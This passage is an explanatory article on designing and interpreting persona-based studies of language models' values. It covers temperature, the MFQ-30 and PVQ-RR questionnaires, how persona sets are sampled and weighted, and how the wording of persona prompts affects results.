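# Measuring the values of language models with large sets of randomized personas: how to design the study and how to read the result

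## What the method does and the terms it uses

Role-play at scale is a method for studying the values that a large language model expresses in its answers. A large language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text by predicting how a given text continues. Researchers ask the model the same questions about values hundreds of times, each time telling it to answer as a different, randomly generated person, and then analyse the pattern across all the answers. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) named the method in *Language Models Show Stable Value Orientations Across Diverse Role-Plays*. They were looking for a tendency they called inertia, in which the model's answers stay much the same when the person described in the prompt changes.

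### One query from start to finish

A study starts with a persona set, a collection of descriptions of people and the rule that produced them. Lee and colleagues filled in a template by drawing a random value for each of about a dozen attributes, such as age, country, income and religion. One resulting persona is a divorced Black Muslim man of 33 who was born in Macao and lives in Italy. He has children, owns or manages a farm, is at the top of the income scale and has no schooling beyond early childhood education.

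The persona prompt contains this description and an instruction to think and answer as the man described. A questionnaire item follows, in this case about how relevant "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is to deciding if something is right or wrong. The prompt requires the model to choose one of six lettered options, from A, "Not at all relevant", to F, "Extremely relevant", so "it depends" is not an allowed answer. Researchers call this format forced choice.

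Chat models often reply with a paragraph instead of a letter, so Lee and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, read each reply and extract the chosen option. They then converted the letter to a number, from 0 for A to 5 for F. If the reply to the farmer's question amounted to "very relevant", option E, they recorded a 4 for that model, persona and item.

The researcher repeats the same questions with each persona. With 200 personas, the 30 scored items of one questionnaire yield 6,000 ratings per model, and the 57 items of another yield 11,400. A macro-level trend is a pattern that appears only after pooling these ratings, such as a mean or a most frequent option.

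### Why the answers vary

Two ratings of the same item can differ because the personas differ or because of chance. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce "E" on one run and "F" on the next.

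A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, write out the relation for a prompt that asks the model to begin its reply with a digit from 0 to 5. The model gives every digit a raw score, and the gap between two scores, divided by the temperature, fixes how much likelier one digit is than the other. For digits $a$ and $b$ with scores $s_a$ and $s_b$, at temperature $T$, their formula implies

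$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{(s_a - s_b)/T}.$$

For example, if a model gives the digit 5 a score of 3 and the digit 4 a score of 2, with the other digits too low to matter, then at a temperature of 1 it answers 5 about 73% of the time and 4 about 27% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it answers 4 less than once in 20,000 runs. The model's relative preference is the same in both cases, but at 0.1 its answers look completely certain. Costa and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.1, while Lee and colleagues kept each provider's default settings, so the spreads of their ratings are not directly comparable.

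Ratings vary by chance when one persona answers the same item repeatedly, and they also vary from one persona to another. Suppose one persona, asked the same item four times, gives ratings of 5, 5, 4 and 5, and another gives 2, 3, 2 and 2. The scatter around each persona's own average is within-persona variability. The gap between the averages, 4.75 and 2.25, reflects between-persona variability. Separating the two requires asking the same persona the same item more than once. Costa and colleagues asked each of 100 personas each item ten times, which came to 30,000 requests per model. In the main experiment of Lee and colleagues, each persona received each item only once, so a rating of 4 may reflect both the persona and chance.

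The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a very large body of text. At this stage the model only continues the text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning is further training on examples that pair a request with a suitable response. It makes the model treat "answer as this person" as a task to carry out.

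Developers usually train the model on human preferences next. People compare answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training can make a model more helpful and less offensive, and it can also push its answers to moral questions in one direction.

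Outside researchers cannot easily tell how much each stage of training contributes to a measured leaning. Costa and colleagues found that the stability of repeated answers differed about 33-fold between the most and least stable of 15 models, and that models from one developer resembled each other closely. They infer that the later stages of training determine this stability. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because they did not compare a model before and after those stages.

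### The two questionnaires and their scores

Lee and colleagues took both of their questionnaires from research on people. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek, is based on the idea that moral judgment rests on five concerns: Harm, Fairness, Ingroup, Authority and Purity. The MFQ-30 version has 30 scored items, and the farmer's item about emotional suffering is one of the six for Harm. For half of the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is, and for the other half they rate their agreement with a statement such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". Some descriptions give the length as 32 because they include two unscored items that detect inattentive respondents.

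Each of the five concerns is a dimension, meaning a value or moral concern scored from several items. On the paper form, a person adds up six ratings from 0 to 5 for each dimension, giving a total between 0 and 30. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on Harm and 12.6 on Purity. Studies of language models usually report the mean rating instead, which makes these scores about 3.4 and 2.1.

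The second questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, is based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The theory defines a value as a broad goal that guides a person across situations, and it arranges values in a circle where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Stimulation, the wish for novelty and excitement, is opposite security. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that researchers may divide the circle into as many or as few values as suit their purpose, and that the PVQ-RR can be scored as 4, 10 or 19 values. Lee and colleagues used 10.

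Each item on the form for human respondents describes another person in one sentence, and the respondent rates how similar that person is to them. Lee and colleagues instead addressed the sentence directly to the persona, as in "It is important to you to form your views independently", an item for Self-Direction. Two of the six response options express dissimilarity and four express similarity. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, explain that people tend to think it socially desirable to call values important, so the scale needs finer steps on the similarity side. A model that chose options at random would therefore pick one expressing similarity two-thirds of the time.

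Some respondents rate everything highly, so their high raw mean on Tradition is weak evidence that they value tradition in particular. The usual remedy is a centred score, which is a respondent's mean rating on a dimension minus their mean rating over all items. A persona that averages 4.5 on Tradition and 4.0 overall gets +0.5, and so does a persona that averages 2.5 on Tradition and 2.0 overall. Schwartz considers these relative priorities more useful than raw means for most purposes, because values influence behaviour through trade-offs with other values.

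Centring makes each score relative to the average across all items. In one persona set GPT-4o scored +0.64 on Harm, +0.53 on Fairness, −0.42 on Ingroup, −0.28 on Authority and −0.47 on Purity. These scores add up to roughly zero, as they must when every dimension has the same number of items. The negative Purity score therefore does not show that GPT-4o rejected purity as a moral concern, since it might have rated purity "somewhat relevant" throughout and harm higher.

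### Where the method came from

Before 2024, most studies of this kind gave a human questionnaire directly to a model, and the results were hard to trust. Lee and colleagues cite Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), who showed that the answers changed with the phrasing of the prompt, and Dorner and colleagues (2023), who described a bias towards agreement. Lee and colleagues also note doubts about whether a model's reports about itself can be believed.

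The method uses many random personas instead of relying on any single prompt. Each persona pushes the model's answers in some direction, and if the directions are varied enough, the average of all the answers should reveal a tendency that no particular persona produced. Proponents argue that pooling also makes the method less dependent on the truthfulness of individual self-reports. This second claim is weaker, because averaging would not remove a distortion common to all the answers.

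Lee and colleagues tested seven models between April and June 2024: Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They generated three sets of 200 personas and compared scores across the sets. The revised paper, *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2026), appeared in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). By then the newest of the seven models was two years old, and developers had replaced all of them, so the figures are best read as a test of the method on models from early 2024. Costa and colleagues used later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but they also used different personas and a different procedure, so their study does not repeat the earlier one.

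### Three questions that one study may be asking

Researchers use persona studies to answer at least three questions, which call for different comparisons.

One question is which of a model's leanings persist when its persona changes. To answer it, the researcher varies the personas and looks for items or dimensions on which the answers hardly change. Lee and colleagues were mainly interested in this question, which can be answered without data from people.

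Another property is steerability, which is how far personas can move the model's answers. The natural starting point for measuring it is the no-persona baseline, the model's answers to the same items when the prompt describes nobody. Costa and colleagues collected this baseline by putting each MFQ-30 item to every model ten times without a persona. Suppose that a model's ratings on Harm cluster tightly around 4.5 under 200 personas. Those ratings alone don't show how far the personas moved the model. If the baseline is also 4.5, they barely moved it, but if the baseline is 3, they moved it a long way, and nearly all of them moved it to about the same place. The baseline isn't neutral, because training still shapes the model's answers when it has no persona.

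Anyone who hopes to use personas in place of survey respondents also needs to know how well the model imitates real groups, which requires answers from members of those groups. Lee and colleagues collected none because they thought people and language models differ too much for the comparison always to be meaningful. Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, but they caution that comparing average scores between cultures can give biased results, so using their data as a reference would require care.

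A breakdown of Tradition scores by religion shows how the same ratings can answer one of these questions and leave another open. Lee and colleagues computed it from 25,630 answers by Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Cohere's Command R+. Non-religious personas averaged 2.48, while the averages for the seven religious groups ranged from 3.76 for Protestants to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. The largest difference between two religious categories was 1.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.005 between men and women.

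The religion in a persona prompt shifts the answers on Tradition considerably, so the pooled average, about 3.85 if all eight categories count equally, is poor evidence of a leaning that survives changes of persona. These numbers don't show whether the models imitate believers and non-believers well. The direction of the gap is plausible, but a model that had absorbed a crude stereotype of religious people would produce a gap in the same direction. To find out whether the true gap is 1.5 points or half a point, researchers would have to ask religious and non-religious people the Tradition items and compare their answers.

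## Choosing the personas

Because religious and non-religious personas score differently on Tradition, the pooled average depends on how many of each the researcher includes. Researchers build persona sets in four main ways. They draw every attribute independently, copy the attributes of real people from a survey or census, have a language model write the descriptions, or select personas from a large pool until the set matches a population. These methods produce different mixes of personas, and in some of them a language model's preferences affect the mix before the questionnaire starts.

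### How the mix changes the average

A pooled mean is a weighted average of group means. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the personas and has a mean rating of $m_g$, the pooled mean is

$$M = \sum_g w_g m_g.$$

Lee and colleagues gave their eight religious categories equal probability, so each has a weight of about one eighth. The table below applies the formula to their Tradition means, first with equal shares and then with the shares of an invented country where most people are Protestant, Catholic or non-religious.

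| Religious category | Mean Tradition rating | Equal shares | Invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-religious | 2.48 | 12.5% | 30% |
| Protestant | 3.76 | 12.5% | 40% |
| Roman Catholic | 3.89 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Hindu | 4.02 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Jewish | 4.04 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Buddhist | 4.05 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Muslim | 4.22 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Orthodox | 4.32 | 12.5% | 2% |
| **Pooled mean** | | **3.85** | **3.44** |

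The pooled mean falls by 0.41 points although no model has changed its answers. With other shares it could lie anywhere between 2.48 and 4.32. Equal shares are as much a choice as any other mix, and no country's population is one eighth Jewish, one eighth Hindu and one eighth non-religious.

Drawing more personas under the same rule does not help, because the shares stay the same. So the close agreement between the three persona sets of Lee and colleagues cannot show whether a different rule would have given different averages. Researchers can test this by recomputing each mean under several plausible mixes, using answers they already have. If religion doesn't affect the answers on a dimension, that dimension's mean will barely move. Weighting makes the mean somewhat less precise. With 200 personas in eight equal groups, weighted to match the invented country above, the mean is about as precise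 as one from 86 unweighted personas.

Political scientists have met the same problem in conjoint experiments, where respondents choose between hypothetical candidates with randomised attributes such as age, sex and party. The analyst then estimates how much one attribute, such as being a woman, changes a candidate's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other attributes. Brandon de la Cuesta, Naoki Egami and Kosuke Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, pointed out that this average depends on the distribution of the other attributes, and that the usual uniform distribution can be far from that of real candidates. They recommend using the real distribution, either when creating the profiles or when analysing the choices, and both methods also apply to persona sets.

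The mean rating in a persona study is more sensitive to the mix of attributes than an average effect is. The mean changes with the mix if any attribute affects the rating, whereas the average effect of being a woman depends on the mix only if attributes interact, for example if voters respond to a candidate's sex differently in different parties.

### Independent draws for every attribute

Lee and colleagues took their personas' attributes from the World Values Survey, a large international survey. They describe it as their source of demographic probabilities, but they also report sampling uniformly within each category, so in effect they used only the survey's list of options and ignored how common each answer was.

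| Attribute | Number of values | Expected personas per value, in a set of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 100 |
| Age (20 to 80) | 61 | 3 |
| Income level | 10 | 20 |
| Children (yes or no) | 2 | 100 |
| Marital status | 6 | 33 |
| Education | 9 | 22 |
| Employment status | 3 | 67 |
| Occupation group | 10 | 20 |
| Ethnic group | 6 | 33 |
| Religion | 8 | 25 |
| Country of birth | 100 | 2 |
| Country of residence | 100 | 2 |

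Multiplying the number of options for each attribute gives about 1.9 trillion possible personas, so a set of 200 contains roughly one in every nine billion. A random sample of this size can still estimate an average over all of them, just as a poll of a thousand people can describe a nation. But 200 personas are too few to support conclusions about particular combinations of attributes. On average, such a set contains two or three Muslim farm owners, and about 13 of the 100 countries never appear as a place of residence.

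Lee and colleagues chose uniform draws because comparisons between groups are more reliable when the groups are equal in size. In a set of 200 personas that mirrored a population, a religion held by 1% of people would have only two personas. Comparing those two with a group of 25 would involve about 2.6 times as much uncertainty as comparing two groups of 25. Drawing each attribute independently also means that, apart from chance, religion has no connection with age, income or education, so a difference between Muslim and non-religious personas cannot be due to age.

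The drawback is that the set contains many improbable people. If the draws are independent, about 24 of every 200 personas are 70 or older and still employed, about two are under 25 with a doctorate, and around nine combine primary schooling or less with one of the two highest income levels. Both personas that Lee and colleagues print have this last combination. One is the farm owner from Macao, and the other is a Black Protestant man born in Romania and living in Uruguay, who also has only early childhood education, works part-time in a semi-skilled job and has an income of 9 out of 10. Both men could exist, as some rich farmers without schooling do, but such people are rare in most populations.

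Both men are also migrants. Lee and colleagues describe "randomly selecting a value for each attribute", and if this means that they drew birthplace and residence separately, about 99% of the personas would live outside their country of birth. Several questionnaire items are ambiguous for such people. One Ingroup item of the MFQ-30 is "I am proud of my country's history", and for the farmer this could refer to Macao, China or Italy. PVQ-RR items refer to honouring the traditional practices of "your culture" and to "your country" protecting itself against threats. A low Ingroup score could therefore arise partly because almost all the personas are emigrants. Drawing one country and using it for both attributes in most personas would avoid the problem.

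Researchers still use the uniform rule. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, applied it to gender, age, occupation, family income, parents' education and personality. The personas were employed, unemployed or students, and their ages ran from 20 to 85, so about one in ten should be a student of 65 or older. The exception was mental health, where half of the personas had no symptoms, 20% had depression, 20% anxiety and 10% stress, a mix loosely based on Italian surveys from the COVID-19 lockdown. This compromise is sensible because it sets realistic shares for the attribute closest to what the questionnaires measured, which was depression, anxiety, stress and life satisfaction. A study of values could likewise set realistic shares for religion.

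### What models do with unlikely combinations

Improbable personas are a problem if models play them less well than ordinary ones. Andy Liu, Mona Diab and Daniel Fried (2024) studied this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They called a persona "incongruous" if it combined traits that rarely occur together in human survey data. A political liberal who favours higher military spending would be an example. According to Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, Liu, Diab and Fried found that models' text for such personas deviated systematically from what the descriptions called for.

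Contradictory personas could also explain apparent inertia. If a model gave less weight to a contradictory description and fell back on its default answers, its ratings would stay the same from persona to persona. The researcher would then mistake the effect of unconvincing personas for a firm value orientation. This cannot fully explain the results, because the Tradition means show that the models clearly responded to religion in the same kind of persona. It could still partly explain why other dimensions moved less.

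Amidei and colleagues offer newer evidence from a slightly different task. They gave five models the answers to a short personality questionnaire and asked each model to invent the person behind them. In one condition, they changed the answers so that every respondent had the highest possible score on psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, and left the other answers alone. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the trait to gender identity, and they worry that the models treat a minority as disordered. They suggest that extreme traits, like unlikely combinations, push a model towards stereotypes, but they did not test this analogy. Their models were also writing personas, not answering questions about values.

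There is therefore little direct evidence on how implausible personas change value ratings, but researchers can test for the effect in their own data by sorting personas into plausible and implausible groups and comparing the two groups' average ratings. The sorting rule should be fixed in advance, such as no doctorates before 25. This check doesn't work for migration when birthplace and residence are assigned independently, because only about two personas in 200 live where they were born, which is too few for a useful comparison.

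### Copying the attributes of real people

The most direct way to avoid odd combinations is to pick a survey respondent at random and copy all of that person's attributes into the persona. A farmer's income, schooling and country then come from the same real person. Drawing each attribute independently can match the share of each attribute (the marginal distributions) but still get the shares of the combinations (the joint distribution) wrong. For example, if 10% of a population hold doctorates and 10% are in the lowest income group, independent draws put 1% of personas in both, whereas in most real populations the overlap is much smaller.

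Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, sampled 1,000 personas for each US state from the joint distribution of age, sex, race and state in Census Bureau data, without using a language model. These personas are realistic but have few attributes, because public data rarely give the joint distribution of more than a few. Adding income or health insurance from separate tables means drawing them independently, and Li and colleagues note that this could produce a person who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford insurance.

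One partial remedy is to draw from the separate tables and have a language model throw out invalid combinations. Li and colleagues note that this does not calibrate the remaining personas to the real joint distribution. The model may also rely on stereotypes when it decides which combinations are invalid.

Using whole survey respondents has a further advantage over using census tables if the survey also asked about values. The researcher can then compare the model's answers with those of the actual person, which a study of imitation requires. However, the set will lack people the survey missed, such as those who refused to take part or live in countries it didn't cover, and small groups will remain small. The attributes are also correlated, which makes simple comparisons harder to interpret. If religious respondents are older than non-religious ones, a difference in Tradition mixes the effect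 of the stated religion with that of the stated age. Researchers can adjust for this statistically, but they need more personas to do it well.

### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can write thousands of varied personas at little cost and can include habits, hobbies and opinions that censuses don't record. The best-known collection is PersonaHub, which Ge and colleagues presented in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024). They built it to make synthetic data varied, so it may not resemble any real population.

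Li and colleagues tested how the added detail affects the answers. They had six open-source models extend their census personas in three ways. The first added facts such as income and occupation, chosen from Census Bureau categories. The second also added political affiliation and leisure interests in the model's own words. In the third, the model wrote a free-form description of the person. The models then voted as these people in simulated US presidential elections.

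When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, the bare census personas came closest to the actual 2024 vote. The simulated vote moved further left as the model contributed more of the description, and with free descriptions the Democratic candidate won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same drift, although the training data presumably contained those results. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted. But Li and colleagues report that Yi-34B Chat favoured the right.

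The drift also appeared outside politics. As the personas contained more model-written content, the simulated people increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the results show that preferences changed between persona types, but not how far they were from human answers.

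The descriptions explain part of the pattern. As the models added detail, the descriptions became more positive and more subjective, often using words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioning hardship. Some also contained the answer to the question the persona was asked. Li and colleagues print a sample persona who is a liberal, an atheist and a Democrat, so a Democratic vote from him only repeats his description. The same can happen with values. If a model describes someone as devoted to family, a high rating on caring for close relatives is weak evidence of how the answering model responds to personas in general.

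Having a model write the personas is a serious flaw in a study of that model's own leanings. Its preferences affect both the personas it writes and the answers it gives as them, and the final ratings do not separate the two effects. Having another model write the personas only replaces one set of preferences with another.

The people that Amidei and colleagues' five models invented from the unaltered personality answers show how much the writers differ. Those answers came from 826 simulated questionnaires and contained no direct information about race, religion or politics.

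| Model writing the personas | White | Female | Agnostic or atheist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 26% | 85% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 91% | 95% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 88% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 22% | 39% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 0% | 24% | 33% |

Black people made up at most 1% of any model's personas, and none of the personas were Muslim or Jewish. Most were around 30, lived in large American cities and worked in fields that require a degree. Yet when the models answered the personality questionnaire again as these personas, their average scores stayed close to the originals. So a persona set can pass a check on the trait it was built from and still leave out most of the world's population.

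The earlier Tradition means give a rough idea of the consequences. Suppose agnostics and atheists score like the non-religious personas of Lee and colleagues, and Christians score like the average of their three Christian groups. A set with the religious mix of GPT-4o's personas would then average about 2.7 on Tradition, and a set with the mix of Llama 3.2 3B's personas would average about 3.6. This difference of nearly a full point would come only from the choice of the model that wrote the descriptions.

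### Selecting personas to match a population

Researchers can select personas from a pool instead of accepting whatever mix it contains. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, began with posts by individual authors on blogs, Reddit and Twitter. They had Llama 3.3 70B summarise each author as a persona and discarded those that a second check rated as poor, which left more than 160,000. A model then completed a personality questionnaire as each persona, and Hu and colleagues compared the answers with those of about a million people from 223 countries and regions.

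Their selection rests on a ratio. For a persona whose answers are $x$, it is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{persona}}(x)},$$

where the numerator is how common such answers are among people and the denominator is how common they are in the pool. If 60% of the personas come out as extraverts but only 50% of people do, each extravert gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and each introvert a weight of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Hu and colleagues kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights. They then used optimal transport, a method that finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, to estimate how far each persona's answers lay from the human ones. Personas that lay closer had a better chance of entering the final set of 5,000.

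The selection worked well on the personality questionnaire used for the matching. The final set's distance from the human answers, averaged over three models and four distance measures, was 0.19, compared with 0.26 for a random selection from the same pool. The best of six public persona sets scored 0.38, and a set that appears to be PersonaHub scored 0.45.

Matching reduced the distance by 29% on the questionnaire it was fitted to, but by only 5% on three other psychological questionnaires. On those three, the final set still beat the best public set by a third, but almost nine tenths of that advantage was already present in the random selection, so most of the improvement came from starting with the writing of real people. A persona set that matches people's personalities does not necessarily match their values. Hu and colleagues also rewrote personas to fit particular regions and tested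 them on the World Values Survey. On one of their distance measures, the rewritten personas came only 2% to 7% closer to the human answers than the original pool, depending on the region.

This kind of selection is reasonable for simulating a population, but it can be circular when the aim is to measure the model's own leanings, because the model's answers determine which personas are kept. For example, a model might rate Harm at 4.5 under most personas, while people average 3.4. Selecting personas to match human Harm ratings would favour the few that produced low ratings and move the pooled mean towards 3.4. The researcher might then conclude that the model has no particular leaning, because the selection removed the evidence of one. Weighting by religion, as in the first table, avoids this problem because the shares come from a census rather than from the model's answers.

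### Which rule to use, and what to report

Drawing each persona's attributes independently is useful for studying which leanings persist across personas or how far personas can move the answers. It gives every group a reasonable number of personas and keeps the attributes uncorrelated. The main corrections needed are to link birthplace with residence, exclude the few combinations that make no sense, and report averages under more than one mix of religions. A study of how well a model imitates real groups should instead take the attributes from real respondents. A study can also put the same questions to both sets of personas, and the difference between the two averages measures how much the sampling method affects the result.

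Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them, and many researchers do not. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) examined 63 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2023 and April 2025 at leading conferences on AI and language processing. Of these, 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population", and 41 did not explicitly discuss in their main text whether their personas were representative. These figures are not specific to value studies, because the review covers all kinds of persona research, including work on chatbots that keep a consistent character. The review also excluded preprints and papers that use a word other than "persona".

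Gender appeared in 25 of the studies, age in 19, race or ethnicity in 17, political views in 16, education in 14 and religion in 12. About half of the studies named no sociodemographic attribute in their main text. In Lee and colleagues' data, sex made almost no difference to Tradition, while religion made a large difference, so the attribute researchers include most often is not necessarily the one that matters most for values.

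Batzner and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with six headings, which translate into questions for a study of this kind:

- **Application:** What is the study measuring, and for what use?
- **Population:** Whom do the personas represent, and which attributes describe them?
- **Data source:** Where did the personas come from, and did a language model write any part of them?
- **Ecological validity:** Do the personas reflect the relevant population, and does the experiment resemble the way people actually use the model?
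- **Reproducibility:** Are the code and the complete persona set public?
- **Generalizability:** Did the researchers compare groups and baselines, and did they state their funding, background and limitations?

The personas need not represent any particular population, provided that the researchers say so. Lee and colleagues, for example, state that their personas do not reproduce any population's distribution. For reproducibility, Batzner and colleagues ask for the full set of personas and the share of each attribute, because they often found only a few examples in public repositories. Two printed personas may lead a reader to suspect that nearly everyone in a set is a migrant, but the reader needs the full set to confirm it. Lee and colleagues state that they have released their persona sets and code, so other researchers can count how many personas have a given attribute.

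## Wording the persona prompt

A researcher can convey a persona's attributes by telling the model that it is a Hispanic woman, telling it that its name is Ms. Garcia, or asking it to predict how a Hispanic woman would answer. If these wordings lead to different ratings, a study that uses only one of them can't separate the model's leanings from the effect of the wording.

### One person in nine forms

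In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) examined the prompts in 47 earlier papers and found two main differences, one of which was the format used to give the model its role. Direct prompts, which begin with words such as "You are", appeared in 30 papers. Third-person prompts, which begin with "Think of" and ask how that person would answer, appeared in 14. Interview prompts appeared in 4. They contain a short conversation in which the persona has already answered some questions about themselves, and the model has to answer the last question.

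The papers also signalled the persona's social group in three ways. Twenty-six used an explicit term such as "Hispanic woman", twelve used labelled categories, as on a form, and four used names that suggest a gender and an ethnic group. Combining the three formats with the three signals gives nine kinds of prompt, shown here for the same woman.

| | Name | Explicit term | Labelled category |
|---|---|---|---|
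| **Direct** | "You are a person named Ms. Garcia" | "You are a Hispanic woman" | "You are a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'" |
| **Third person** | "Think of a person named Ms. Garcia" | "Think of a Hispanic woman" | "Think of a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'" |
| **Interview** | The interviewer asks for her name, and she gives it as Ms. Garcia | She answers two questions with "I am a woman" and "I am Hispanic" | She answers them with "I identify as 'female'" and "I consider myself to be 'Hispanic'" |

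The way a prompt indicates a persona's group could matter because explicit terms and names appear in different kinds of training text. Lutz and colleagues expected explicit terms to trigger stereotypes more readily than names, since training texts may link these terms more closely to supposed characteristics of the group.

### How much the form mattered

They tested the nine forms on five open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, and OLMo 2 32B and 7B. They gave each form two phrasings, such as "You are" and "Act as", to separate the effect of the form from that of incidental wording. In two open tasks, the models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios as members of 15 groups, which combined five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. Each model wrote 100 texts for every combination of group, form and phrasing, or 27,000 texts per task.

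The third task used 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center. It covered only 8 groups, because the human data did not include Middle Eastern or nonbinary respondents. Each group had ten surnames, so the three name forms produced 30 prompts per group, and the other six forms produced one each. Combining these 36 prompts with two phrasings, 8 groups and 100 questions gave 57,600 survey prompts. Lutz and colleagues ran each prompt once and recorded the probability the model gave each answer option.

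The open and survey tasks needed different measures. For the open tasks, they argued that a model should not write very differently for different groups, because race and gender alone reveal little about how people describe themselves. They counted marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in those of the reference groups, white people and men. For Black women these included "resilience" and "strength", and for Hispanic men "salsa".

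Real groups in the survey differ, so the test measured how closely the model matched them. It used the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. A perfect match scores 0, and random answers scored 0.25.

The table gives the average change from replacing an explicit term with a name, or a direct prompt with an interview, after adjusting for the group and the other features of the prompt. Negative numbers are improvements, and "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

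| Model | Marked words: name | Marked words: interview | Survey distance: name | Survey distance: interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | 0.000 (n.s.) | −0.002 (n.s.) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | +0.005 | −0.019 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | +0.003 (n.s.) | −0.009 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | +0.001 (n.s.) | −0.006 |

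Names and interviews reduced stereotyped wording in all five models. Labelled categories helped less, and third-person prompts did about as badly as direct ones. The largest single effect was on which language OLMo 2 32B used. When a direct prompt used the explicit term, the model wrote 72% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the whole prompt was in English. With names or interviews, it wrote all of them in English. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the interview format raised the non-English share from 8% to 13%.

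Interviews also made models leave the role more often, by refusing or by answering as an AI assistant. For some groups and forms, Gemma 3 27B did so in every self-description. Lutz and colleagues removed these texts before the analysis, and with fewer texts, a word is less likely to count as significantly more frequent. This may explain part of Gemma's large decrease in marked words, but not the decrease in Llama 3.3 70B or the OLMo models, which rarely left the role.

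Models sometimes associated surnames that are common among Black Americans, such as Jeanbaptiste, with people in France. A surname also cannot convey income, schooling or number of children, so a value study with a dozen attributes has to state most of them outright. The interview format can cover every attribute, since the persona can answer a question about each one.

In the survey task, the form of the prompt made little difference. OLMo 2 7B gave the best match. With explicit terms or labelled categories, using an interview instead of a direct prompt lowered its distance from 0.14 to 0.12, but with names the distance stayed at 0.14. In every model, the distance was 0.030 to 0.041 lower for Black than for white personas, a larger difference than any effect of the format.

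For Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, most distances were no better than those of random answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases, but real groups rarely agree that closely. It often picked the majority's answer, so its main error was in the spread of opinion.

Wording can change the answers even when these differences are small, because the distance measures only how far the answers are from human ones. Suppose a human group averages 3.0 on an item, and the model's rating is 2.6 with one wording and 3.4 with another. Both ratings are 0.4 away from the human average, but they differ from each other by 0.8. A change of that size could matter a great deal in a study of the model's own leanings.

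### Which findings survive rewording

Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence on how robust persona results are. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared two ways of obtaining advice about personal conflicts. In one, the model answered in English as a native speaker of another language, such as Korean. In the other, it answered in that language, and the answer was translated into English. When the model had to choose one of three courses of action, it chose confrontation 32.3% of the time with the persona and 28.8% of the time when answering in the other language.

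To check the persona wording, the researchers added two versions that also mentioned growing up with the language or currently using it. They ran all three on 100 questions, 12 languages and two models. Of 17 measures of linguistic style, 14 kept the same direction under every wording. The other three reversed, but for those the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. All eight measures of practical guidance kept their direction, as did the shift towards confrontation. The sizes of the differences changed. Because the three wordings were similar, this was a milder test than replacing a direct prompt with an interview.

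Rankings of personas that score almost alike are much less stable. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave five small open models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers. They tested 41 personas, such as "a lawyer" and "an old person", under four persona wordings, four task wordings and three temperatures, or 48 settings in all. The shortest persona wording was just "a lawyer". The most elaborate instructed the model to adopt the lawyer's identity and answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity".

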